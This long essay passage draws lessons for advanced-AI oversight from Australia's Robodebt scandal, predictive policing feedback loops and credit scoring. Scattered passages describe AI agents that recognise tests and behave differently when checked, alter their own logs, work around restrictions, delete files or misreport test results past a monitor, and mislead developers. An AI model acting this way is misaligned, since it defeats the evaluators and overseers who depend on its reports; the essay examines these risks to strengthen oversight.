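Critch and Krueger take a middle position between treating past harms as a guide and dismissing them. They wrote in 2020 that the AI of the time posed no existential risk because its capabilities and uses were too limited. But they argued that solving its safety problems could help later if the solutions still worked on more powerful systems. A technique that worked on existing AI but failed on its successors could create a "false sense of security". They regarded finding out which techniques would generalise as an important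 research problem in its own right.

They extend the point to ethics. Failures of fairness, accountability and transparency are often not safety problems today, because many of them don't directly threaten anyone's life or property. But if AI becomes influential enough, how people govern it could become a matter of survival, just as a badly governed human institution can endanger the public. The same accountability gap that ruins some families when it occurs at a welfare office could do far more harm at an organisation whose AI agents run a country's power stations.

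ARCHES does not discuss benefits software, but its distinction can help to sort the usual remedies for algorithmic harm:

| Remedy | With benefits software | With a capable AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body hears appeals | People who lose money can complain | Still useful when victims know about the harm, but no help with damage that nobody has noticed |
| Auditors test the system on old files | The program treats a test file exactly like a live one | Could mislead if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently |
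| Supervisors read the log | The log records what the program did | Could mislead if the agent can alter the log or writes it itself |
| Managers can switch the system off | Staff return to the old procedure | Still useful while people notice in time and can do without the system |

Whether a remedy still works against advanced AI can depend on how an institution sets it up. A log kept on a separate computer that the agent cannot access remains good evidence even if the agent has an incentive to alter it. Critch and Krueger encourage this kind of scrutiny in ARCHES by discussing the possible bad side effects of each of its 29 research directions.

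These cases offer no general rule for predicting which fixes will last, and the risk of false security is greatest when a fix has a good record. Suppose a regulator approves an AI agent because it made no mistakes on 10,000 old benefit claims. That result would be strong evidence that a formula will handle similar claims correctly, but if the agent can recognise a test, it mainly shows how the agent behaves when it expects to be checked.

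## Why oversight failed in Robodebt

Robodebt's formula could not detect when it was being tested, and anyone could find its flaw with basic arithmetic. Yet lawyers, a Cabinet committee, a tribunal, an ombudsman and a succession of ministers did not stop it for more than four years. The case is much more relevant to advanced AI if these safeguards failed for reasons that could apply to any organisation running any system than if the reasons were specific to Australian welfare.

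Robodebt can be studied closely because two investigations examined it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, covered the whole affair. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to the inquiry's own overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined only whether six of the people involved had acted corruptly.

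### How the formula invented debts

Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they were short of money. The tax office's figures, which came from employers, showed only a person's total earnings over a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights, which officials called income averaging, and treated the result as the person's actual income.

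Here is a simplified example. Someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits with no income. They report all this correctly. Their earnings for the year come to A$26,000, which averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. For each fortnight on benefits, the program calculates an overpayment of

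0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425

and over 13 fortnights a debt of A$425 × 13 = A$5,525. The true debt is zero. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,077.50.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn about the same every fortnight, but it is very unreliable for others. The Department of Human Services, which ran benefit payments, had long used it in a few cases, often with the recipient's agreement. In 2014 the department's own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

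Recipients could correct the figure online before it became a debt, but doing so could require payslips from five years earlier, and the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people towards the website. Many letters went to old addresses. In pilots in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond, and the scheme used averaging for anyone who did not respond.

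The scale was also new. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, but from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The Royal Commission reports that the government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) gives slightly different figures from the Federal Court, which put the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion against 433,000 people and the amount recovered at A$751 million. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims above 500,000 but did not explain how he reached that number. The mothers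 of two young men who had died by suicide testified about what the scheme had done to their sons, and the Royal Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion from Robodebt, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

### Lawyers, Cabinet and staff

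In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the separate department responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A senior colleague strongly advised against the proposal in January 2015. Legal review had therefore identified the problem before the scheme began, but nobody was obliged to act on the advice. When Social Services passed on its objections, Human Services removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief to ministers but did not change the plan.

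The final brief to ministers, in February 2015, still included advice that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

Weeks later, in March 2015, the submission to a Cabinet committee said that legislation was not required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that officials would not change how they assessed income. The committee approved it on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission notes that it was part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The ministers on the committee therefore had little reason to spend long on it. A suspicious reader might have asked how an unchanged method could suddenly justify 866,857 reviews and save A$1.1 billion, but a minister who believed the document would not have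 known there was a legal problem.

Staff were the next safeguard. Under the old system, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records. Robodebt was meant to save money by removing most of that work. Some of the remaining staff saw the results and complained. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, then with more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the department head failed to engage with what she said.

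Officials drafted a brief for the head of the department about the pilots' bad results, but an email from November 2015 records a general manager's advice that it would not go to her. The Royal Commission could not tell whether she had preferred to hear the results orally or whether nobody had dared to tell her. One official testified about the fear of delivering bad news.

### The tribunal and the Ombudsman

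People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members overturned debts based on averaging. On 8 March 2017 one of them, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that a debt existed. He directed the department to recalculate the debt using the person's actual fortnightly pay. The department did not appeal and kept averaging other people's income.

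It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Other recipients could not cite the ruling, and other tribunal members might not know about it. An appeal would have risked a public defeat. If 1% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts had appealed and all had won, 428,670 would still have had a debt. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney called the affair a "complete breakdown of all the accountability checks and balances".

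The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, had a much better chance of stopping the scheme. In January 2017, after heavy press criticism, the office began investigating the scheme, including whether it was lawful. At a meeting on 16 January, officials from Social Services did not mention the 2014 legal advice. Two days later, the department asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice for a new opinion. The lawyer replied that officials could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no legislation or case to support this. The Royal Commission found that this new advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

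When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice on averaging, Social Services sent only the new opinion. But Human Services had separately handed over the 2015 ministerial brief, and the Ombudsman's staff noticed that it mentioned a need for legislation, so they asked again. On 1 March, Social Services also sent the 2014 advice and said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to deal with the objection, which was untrue.

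The Ombudsman had the damaging advice for five weeks before publishing its report. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, told the Royal Commission that he had still had doubts and should have referred the department to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). He had legal powers to compel answers and documents, but the final report left out questions about legality that had been in a draft. It concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the information available, and ministers and officials quoted it to their critics for the next two years. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good".

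In 2019, a later Ombudsman similarly drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report, then removed it after the new head of Human Services said that the legal position was not uncertain.

### Ministers, and how the scheme ended

Ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time. The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question of why the plan no longer needed legislation. Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in 2016, improved the website and the letters but did not question averaging. He also used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

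His successor, Michael Keenan, had less information. The department told him that the scheme's legal basis was sound and that the Ombudsman had endorsed its accuracy. The departments had shaped the Ombudsman's conclusion, but Keenan received it as independent confirmation.

Litigation ended the scheme. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping this would end the case. By then, government lawyers had warned that she was likely to win. Deanna Amato brought another case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. That opinion took five weeks to reach the minister. On 19 November 2019, about five years after the original advice, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely by averaging.

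Comparing the safeguards by what they knew and what they could do brings out a pattern:

| Safeguard | Main source of information | Power over the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at Social Services, 2014 | The proposal and the law | Could only advise |
| Cabinet committee | The departments' submission | Could reject it |
| Front-line staff | Recipients' files | Could only complain |
| Tribunal | Evidence in each appeal | Could overturn one debt at a time |
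| Ombudsman | Mostly the two departments | Could publish criticism or seek a ruling |
| Ministers | Mostly the two departments | Could end it |

The people who saw the fault for themselves had no power to stop the scheme, and those with that power relied on the departments to report the fault. Morrison is a partial exception because he was advised in the 2015 brief that the law would have to change.

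### The anti-corruption findings

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. The NACC decided in April 2024 to take no action, then reopened the matter after its inspector criticised how its commissioner had handled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 the NACC reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

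The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They include Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until 2017. Corrupt conduct has a specific legal meaning, so this finding does not settle how well they did their jobs. The Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Its findings required proof only on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during the investigation are also inadmissible in a criminal trial.

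In both cases, an official misled a body that relied on that official's department for information. But dishonesty is only part of the explanation, because an organisation can also keep information from its overseers by leaving a document in draft. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. The department paid the bill but never had the opinion finalised, and Human Services went on raising debts for more than a year.

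Victims received money through a class action, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. A judge approved the settlement the following June. The University of Queensland values the settlement at A$1.8 billion or more, but most of that must have been refunds and cancelled debts, since the unlawful debts came to A$1.73 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Australia still automates welfare decisions, and in October 2026 it resumed automated penalties that it had suspended.

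### Was the technology to blame?

Paul Henman, who studies digital government at the University of Queensland, argues in *Robodebt cultures and useful idiots* (2025) that the scheme was not a "techno-failure" and directs attention to the cultures behind it. The AI researcher Anton van den Hengel takes a similar view in the University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021). He says the technology did its job very effectively, but "it was asked to do something daft". He later told Bushell-Embling (2023), in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, that the scheme had used no AI, only human decisions applied at scale.

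From July 2015, more than a year before the full launch of the online system, staff ran a manual version of the scheme that already relied on income averaging. The basic error was therefore in the rule and would have occurred without the online system.

Software did make things worse. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. It also let the department apply a bad rule to far more people. The Royal Commission concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm, and warned that more sophisticated AI could have even more disastrous effects. In *Robodebt*, the public administration scholar Don Moynihan likewise treats the case as a warning against adopting AI widely before anyone has shown that it works.

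If Henman is right, we can learn almost nothing from Robodebt about how an AI system itself might go wrong. That removes one reason to compare it with advanced AI, but it also answers the objection that the software was too primitive to be relevant. The overseers were trying to find out what a government department was doing, which was harder than understanding the program. Their task was therefore more like a regulator checking an AI company than an engineer checking an AI agent.

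### Would a human reviewer have helped?

A common proposal for preventing another Robodebt is to have a person review each automated decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 40 such policies and found two problems. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. The policies can also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm works. Green later gave a practical reason for the first problem, telling the Financial Times that overseers are on tight schedules and have many cases to get through (Ford School, *In the Media*, 2025).

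Newer experiments suggest that excessive trust in computers, the usual explanation for failed oversight, may not be the main problem. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, in which people saw the same prediction attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the three. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whichever source it came from. This effect did not appear in the third, which tested civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. These were short exercises with no backlog and no manager demanding savings, so they do not show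 that officials resist bad advice at work.

From February 2017 the department required a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging, but over the next three financial years it still used averaging for between about 52% and 66% of debts. Even attentive, well-rested staff might have produced much the same result, because their instructions allowed averaging. A reviewer of individual cases mostly checks whether a decision follows the rule, so somebody else has to check the rule itself.

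Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, including with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that justification. Robodebt's Cabinet submission counts against this proposal, since it was also a review before launch and it failed because the departments wrote the description. But Cabinet deliberated in secret, while Green's review would be public. When the scheme became visible in late 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, pointed out the problem with averaging within months. A public review in 2015 might well have revealed the problem before anyone got a letter.

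Human review remains the default safeguard in the United States. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes federal and state proposals that rely on it and questions whether it preserves accountability.

### An overseer who depends on the overseen

The mechanism most likely to apply beyond welfare is the dependent overseer, someone whose job is to check an organisation but who relies on that organisation to know what to check. It gets mixed results on the three tests for whether a mechanism carries over to advanced AI.

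The evidence only partly shows that dependence on the departments caused the failure. Emails and drafts show fairly clearly why Cabinet did not know about averaging and why the Ombudsman began without the 2014 advice. They do not show that either would have stopped the scheme if fully informed. The Ombudsman got the advice, doubted the accompanying explanation and still left the question out of its report. Human Services officials saw the report as negotiable, and nobody at the Ombudsman's office corrected them. Dependence explains the gaps in the office's knowledge, but its failure to act on what it knew looks more like deference. The Royal Commission also studied only one failure. A fair estimate of how often dependence leads to disaster would need cases in which a dependent overseer succeeded, and those do not get public inquiries.

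The same conditions hold for advanced AI. An outside evaluator examining an unreleased model usually needs the developer to provide access, explain how the model works and disclose what has already gone wrong. Much of what outsiders know about the Claude incidents of 2026 comes from Anthropic's own disclosures. Private evaluators also lack the Ombudsman's legal power to demand documents, though he was reluctant to use it, and they may worry about losing future access if they press too hard.

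A company's employees can also give information to outsiders, but how free they are to do so is disputed. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. According to the Associated Press, the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, and Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator.

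Australia's reforms aim to make overseers less dependent on the agencies they oversee. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals, that the tribunal's successor publish significant rulings, and that public servants have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. The Parliament of Australia has since considered a bill to strengthen the Ombudsman's powers and create the duty to assist. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, and thinks these measures should be enough to prevent the same kind of corruption. The equivalent for AI would be to give evaluators a right to see a company's incident records and internal test results.

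Robodebt differs from advanced AI in that only people did the misleading, whereas an advanced AI might itself mislead its overseers. An investigator who distrusted the departments could have made up for the documents they withheld by testing the program's results. Suppose the Ombudsman had spent an afternoon recalculating five randomly chosen averaged debts from payslips. If 95% of averaged debts were wrong, as the department's 2014 analysis suggests, the chance that all five would have been correct is 0.05^5, or about 1 in 3 million. Some of the errors may have been small, but five wrong debts out of five would still have been hard to explain away.

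Evaluators can also test AI models directly, which is a great help in finding ordinary errors. But some models already work around restrictions, and a model that could detect when it was being tested would make even this independent check unreliable. The developer might know no more than the evaluator, because it would also be relying on the model's behaviour in tests and the model's reports on its own work. An honest company could then pass on false assurances without knowing it.

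Robodebt is good evidence for one step in a threat model, in which a company's managers hide a known problem from outsiders who rely on them. It provides no evidence about the earlier step, in which a model hides a problem from the company. When both are possible, an evaluator needs sources of information independent of the company, which in turn needs sources independent of the model.

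## Predictive policing and systems that shape their own evidence

Anyone who doubted a Robodebt notice could check it against payslips, which the program could not change. Crime forecasts are harder to check because police go where the software sends them, and the offences they find there go into the records that people use to judge the software. If a forecast overstates crime in one neighbourhood, extra patrols may produce records that seem to confirm it. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data people later use to train or judge it.

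People who think advanced AI fails in new ways worry especially about systems that hide their errors by deceiving their testers. If the errors in a crime forecast can stay hidden without any deception, then hidden errors are partly an old problem, and experience with policing provides some evidence about how to deal with them.

### How the forecasts work

R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) calls tools that forecast locations place-based and tools that forecast individuals person-based. PredPol, which later changed its name to Geolitica, was among the best-known place-based tools. It treats crimes like earthquakes, in which one shock makes aftershocks nearby more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected rate of incidents in an area at time *t*:

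λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's usual rate and each tᵢ is the time of a past incident. The size of the boost from each incident depends on θ, and ω sets how fast the boost fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary yesterday adds about 0.018 to today's expected number of burglaries, and one 30 days ago adds about 0.001. Officers get a map of the areas with the highest totals.

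The formula does not use race or income, but it counts recorded incidents rather than crimes. Someone who smokes cannabis on a street without patrols leaves no record. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, conclude that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime." The problem is worse for drug offences than for burglary, because burglary victims often call the police and drug users do not report themselves. Ensign and colleagues therefore distinguish between *reported* incidents, which come from residents, and *discovered* incidents, which officers find on patrol.

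The best-studied person-based tool is the Strategic Subjects List, which Chicago's police introduced in 2013 to reduce gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that the first version scored people by whom they had been arrested with over the previous five years. A person's score rose if one of those people had later been killed, or had been arrested with someone else who was later killed. Two men with the same friends could therefore get different scores because police had arrested only one of them with those friends. Lum and Isaac report that the list led a police commander to visit Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, at his home in late 2013 and warn him not to commit any more crimes.

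### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues use an urn model to show how a feedback loop can preserve an error. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have 60 past records from A and 40 from B. The urn holds 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the officer finds a crime on every visit.

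After the first day, A has 61 balls with probability 0.6 and 60 balls with probability 0.4. Its expected number is 60.6 out of 101, which is still exactly 60%. The same calculation works for every later day, so A's expected share never moves towards the correct 50%, and the department could collect a million records without learning that the districts are alike. In any single run, A's share fluctuates for a while and then settles at a random value from a Beta(60, 40) distribution. That value averages 60% and lies between about 50% and 70% in 95% of runs.

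The result is stranger when crime rates differ slightly. Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. But it would then supply 54.8% of the new records, because it would get more visits and each visit would find more crime on average. Those records would raise B's share of patrols further. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share tends towards 100%.

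This can take a very long time. If records never expire and chance plays no part, two districts that start with 50 records each will pass the correct split when they have about 270 records between them. B will reach 60% at about 7,200 records, but it will not reach 90% until there are more than a trillion. No city will abandon a district because of a one-point difference in crime. The shift is faster when the difference is larger or records expire sooner. In one of the paper's simulations, based on data from Oakland, California, the busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them when 1% of records expired each round.

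Residents' reports weaken the loop, because people call the police from places where no officer has been sent. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove all of the error, but their formula implies that a good outside source removes most of it. If reports are accurate and get the same weight as officers' discoveries, B's long-run share in the 10% and 11% example is 53.6% instead of 100%.

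The paper's correction is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often police patrol the area. If A gets 60% of patrols, the department discards 60% of the incidents officers discover there, and 40% of those from B. It then keeps 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of a record per day from A and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 from B, so the shares drift towards 50%. The correction changes only the software's input data, so a department could apply it without the vendor's help. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right answer.

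The correction requires a record of where officers went. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), only 2 of 38 US police departments gave its reporters data on when officers had patrolled the predicted areas. The correction also assumes that officers search equally hard everywhere. If they stop twice as many people per visit in district A and so find twice as much crime there, A's corrected share will settle at two-thirds, even though both districts have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work once the crime officers discover no longer reflects the true amount.

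### What happened in simulations and in real cities

A feedback loop operates only if forecasts change where police go or whom they watch, the extra attention produces extra records, and those records raise later forecasts. The evidence for these steps comes from different places.

Lum and Isaac simulated predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs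 at similar rates. They next assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. Over the simulated year, the algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen.

PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum worked at HRDAG, a human rights data group, and explains in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because health surveys measure drug use without relying on police data. She correctly adds that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates being accurate, but it does depend on the assumed 20% figure.

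A randomised trial in Los Angeles tested predictive policing on real patrols between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers in three divisions got a daily map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, where burglary and vehicle crime seemed most likely. PredPol's algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst drew it on the others. Officers did not know which map they had. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports that at average levels of patrol, crime fell 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', although the difference was not statistically significant. The share of arrests by racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly either. Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, but the random assignment makes this the best evidence that a forecast need not add bias.

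The trial compared the software with human analysts, so it could not establish whether both methods were biased. It was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The method changed from day to day, so the analysts would also have had access to any records distorted on days when the algorithm was used, and a slow drift would have affected both sides of the trial. The software also used reported crimes, which are the least vulnerable to feedback.

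Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', which shows how a feedback loop could start. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the difference to higher crime in the algorithm's boxes, and arrests per crime were no higher there. But if a department had fed arrests back into the software, those boxes would have received a large boost in later forecasts, whatever the reason for the arrests. The researchers also say that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or discretionary crimes.

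Patrols can also counteract the feedback loop by deterring crime, an effect the urn model leaves out. In a randomised experiment across 20 Philadelphia police districts, putting a marked car in the predicted areas cut property crime there by an estimated 31%. The estimate is uncertain because crimes were rare in such small areas. Unmarked cars made no meaningful difference.

In Chicago, Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were 50% more likely to have at least one recorded contact with police in the following year. They were no less likely to be shot or killed, and the list had no detectable effect on the city's homicides. Only 3 of the year's 405 homicide victims were on it.

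People on the list were, however, 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on 9 arrests in the listed group and 5 in the comparison group. The police attributed the difference to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, a list meant to identify people at risk of being killed was also affecting whom police arrested, and counting its members' arrests would have overstated its accuracy. The list's developers later said that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version had been involved in gun violence within 18 months. If "involved" includes arrests, some of that 29% could be people who were arrested because they were on the list.

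Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, ignored Geolitica's crime predictions, so the predictions could be checked fairly against crime reports they had not influenced. Officers visited only 129 of the predicted locations, apparently by coincidence. The Markup compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crimes later reported to police, and fewer than 100 matched. Most predictions were bound to miss, because the software made about 80 a day and the city never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. The low hit rate therefore does not show whether the software did better than an analyst would have.

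None of these studies documented a complete feedback loop in a real city. The Los Angeles and Chicago studies show that a forecast can change where arrests happen or who is arrested, but not that those arrests distorted later forecasts. Only the simulations include that step. The loop has been proven to occur under certain conditions, but nobody has shown how often police departments meet them.

Police continue to use predictive policing tools. *Automated Racism*, a 2025 report by Amnesty International UK, found that at least 33 British police forces had used them, 32 to make predictions about places and 11 about individuals. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes US Border Patrol software that searches licence plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags cars for officers to stop. If the agency retrained that software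 on what officers found in the cars they stopped, the new training data would cover none of the cars they let pass.

Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban applies to predictions about individuals, so it doesn't cover most forecasts about places. Amnesty International wants to go further and ban AI risk profiling systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). R Street Institute instead recommends using predictive tools with safeguards and proof that they work.

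### From patrols to training data

The urn model does well on the first test for whether a mechanism carries over, because it isolates the cause. An error persists when a system's output determines what evidence it gets and nobody accounts for this. This can happen without prejudice and outside policing. Ensign and colleagues note that hiring software gets performance data only on people it recommended hiring, and that college admissions and loans have the same problem.

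The same conditions can easily arise in the supervision of advanced AI. Suppose a company's AI agents produce a million transcripts a month, and an AI monitor flags suspicious ones for staff to read. Two kinds of misconduct, deleting files and misreporting test results, each occur in 1,000 transcripts. The monitor flags 600 cases of deleting files and 10 of misreporting, so deleting files looks 60 times as common in the company's records. If staff retrain the monitor on the cases they have read, it will get better at detecting the kind of misconduct it already catches most often.

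Random checks would expose this. If staff also read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the monitor had not flagged, they could expect to find about 4 cases of deleted files and 10 of misreported results. Ensign and colleagues note that the equivalent in policing, sending an officer to a random district, would lead to the right answer.

Training one model on another's output creates a more direct loop. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. The models got worse with each generation and lost rare material first, but keeping a tenth of the original text in every round greatly reduced the damage. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that errors stopped growing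 when developers added model-written text to the original data instead of replacing it. This fits the urn result on residents' reports, in which a steady supply of outside evidence limits an error but may not remove it.

More recent experiments have found errors that are harder to see. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model instructed to like owls wrote lists that contained only numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. The effect did not occur when the two models were built on different base models.

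Grading AI models has a similar problem. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that such graders favour models trained on data from the grader itself or a closely related model. If developers then train the next model on the highest-scoring answers, they can pass the preference on to it. Using several graders helps less if they are all related, since they may share faults.

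These studies show that the conditions for the loop can exist in AI development, and that whether an error grows depends heavily on how much outside evidence developers keep. They used small models or artificial tasks, so they don't measure how large the errors are in the most capable systems.

### When there is no independent measure

The last test is whether something new in advanced AI cancels the mechanism or matters more. Feedback loops should be easier to find in AI systems than in policing, because AI companies can run controlled tests. A company can plant known failures among its transcripts and count how many the monitor catches. It can also rerun a model on the same task under different conditions. A police department can't create crimes to test its software or replay last year's crime under different conditions.

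Other differences make feedback loops harder to find in AI testing. In the urn model, nobody tries to mislead the police, and districts do not react to patrols. An AI model that recognises a test, however, can behave well during it, which adds a clean result to its record. If the developer then moves its limited testing time to areas where models fail more often, the areas where a model behaves differently under test will get the fewest checks. Random sampling is less effective here because it relies on the model behaving the same way in the transcripts staff read as it would unobserved.

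The largest difference is that AI developers sometimes have no independent measure. Lum and Isaac could expose the bias in Oakland's records because a health survey had asked people about drug use without involving the police. Some AI work can also be checked independently. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof regardless of how convincing it sounds, and a program can be tested on new inputs. But if a company asks a model whether a plan for training its successor is safe, there is no survey to check the answer against. Experts may disagree, and waiting to see what happens could allow the harm the company wants to avoid.

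The system can also influence human judgement, which is the obvious substitute. In the experiment on human feedback described earlier, training made models better at convincing evaluators without making their answers more accurate. Similarly, if residents decided which crimes to report by looking at the police department's forecast map, their reports would come from outside the department but would not be independent of the forecast.

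Developers can measure how inaccurate a grader's marks are on questions they can check, such as proofs and programs, and use the result to estimate its accuracy on questions they can't. This works only if the grader makes similar mistakes on both kinds of question. It may not, because training can correct its mistakes on questions with known answers without correcting its mistakes on the rest.

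## Credit scoring and one flaw repeated across many decisions

Distorted police records misdirect patrols in one city, while a flaw in a widely used credit score can affect a borrower's applications to nearly every lender in the country. In the United States, landlords, insurers and employers consult these scores too. If a few AI models come to make decisions for thousands of institutions, we need to know whether errors at that scale only cause more harm or also cause different kinds of harm. Wrong refusals may do more damage when they all fall on the same people, or happen on the same day, than when the same number are scattered.

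### How a credit score is built, and why some scores are noisier

A credit bureau collects reports from lenders on what each person has borrowed and repaid. Developers fit a statistical model to old files to find which features predict later trouble, usually falling at least 90 days behind on a debt. Typical features are missed payments, the size of debts, the number and age of accounts, and recent applications for credit. The score expresses the predicted risk as a single number. US law forbids the use of race, and the scores also leave out income.

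A thin credit file, such as that of someone who opened their only credit card last year, gives the scoring model little data. One or two small blemishes in a thin file, such as a late payment years ago, can lower the score disproportionately, according to a Stanford article that Giving Compass reposted.

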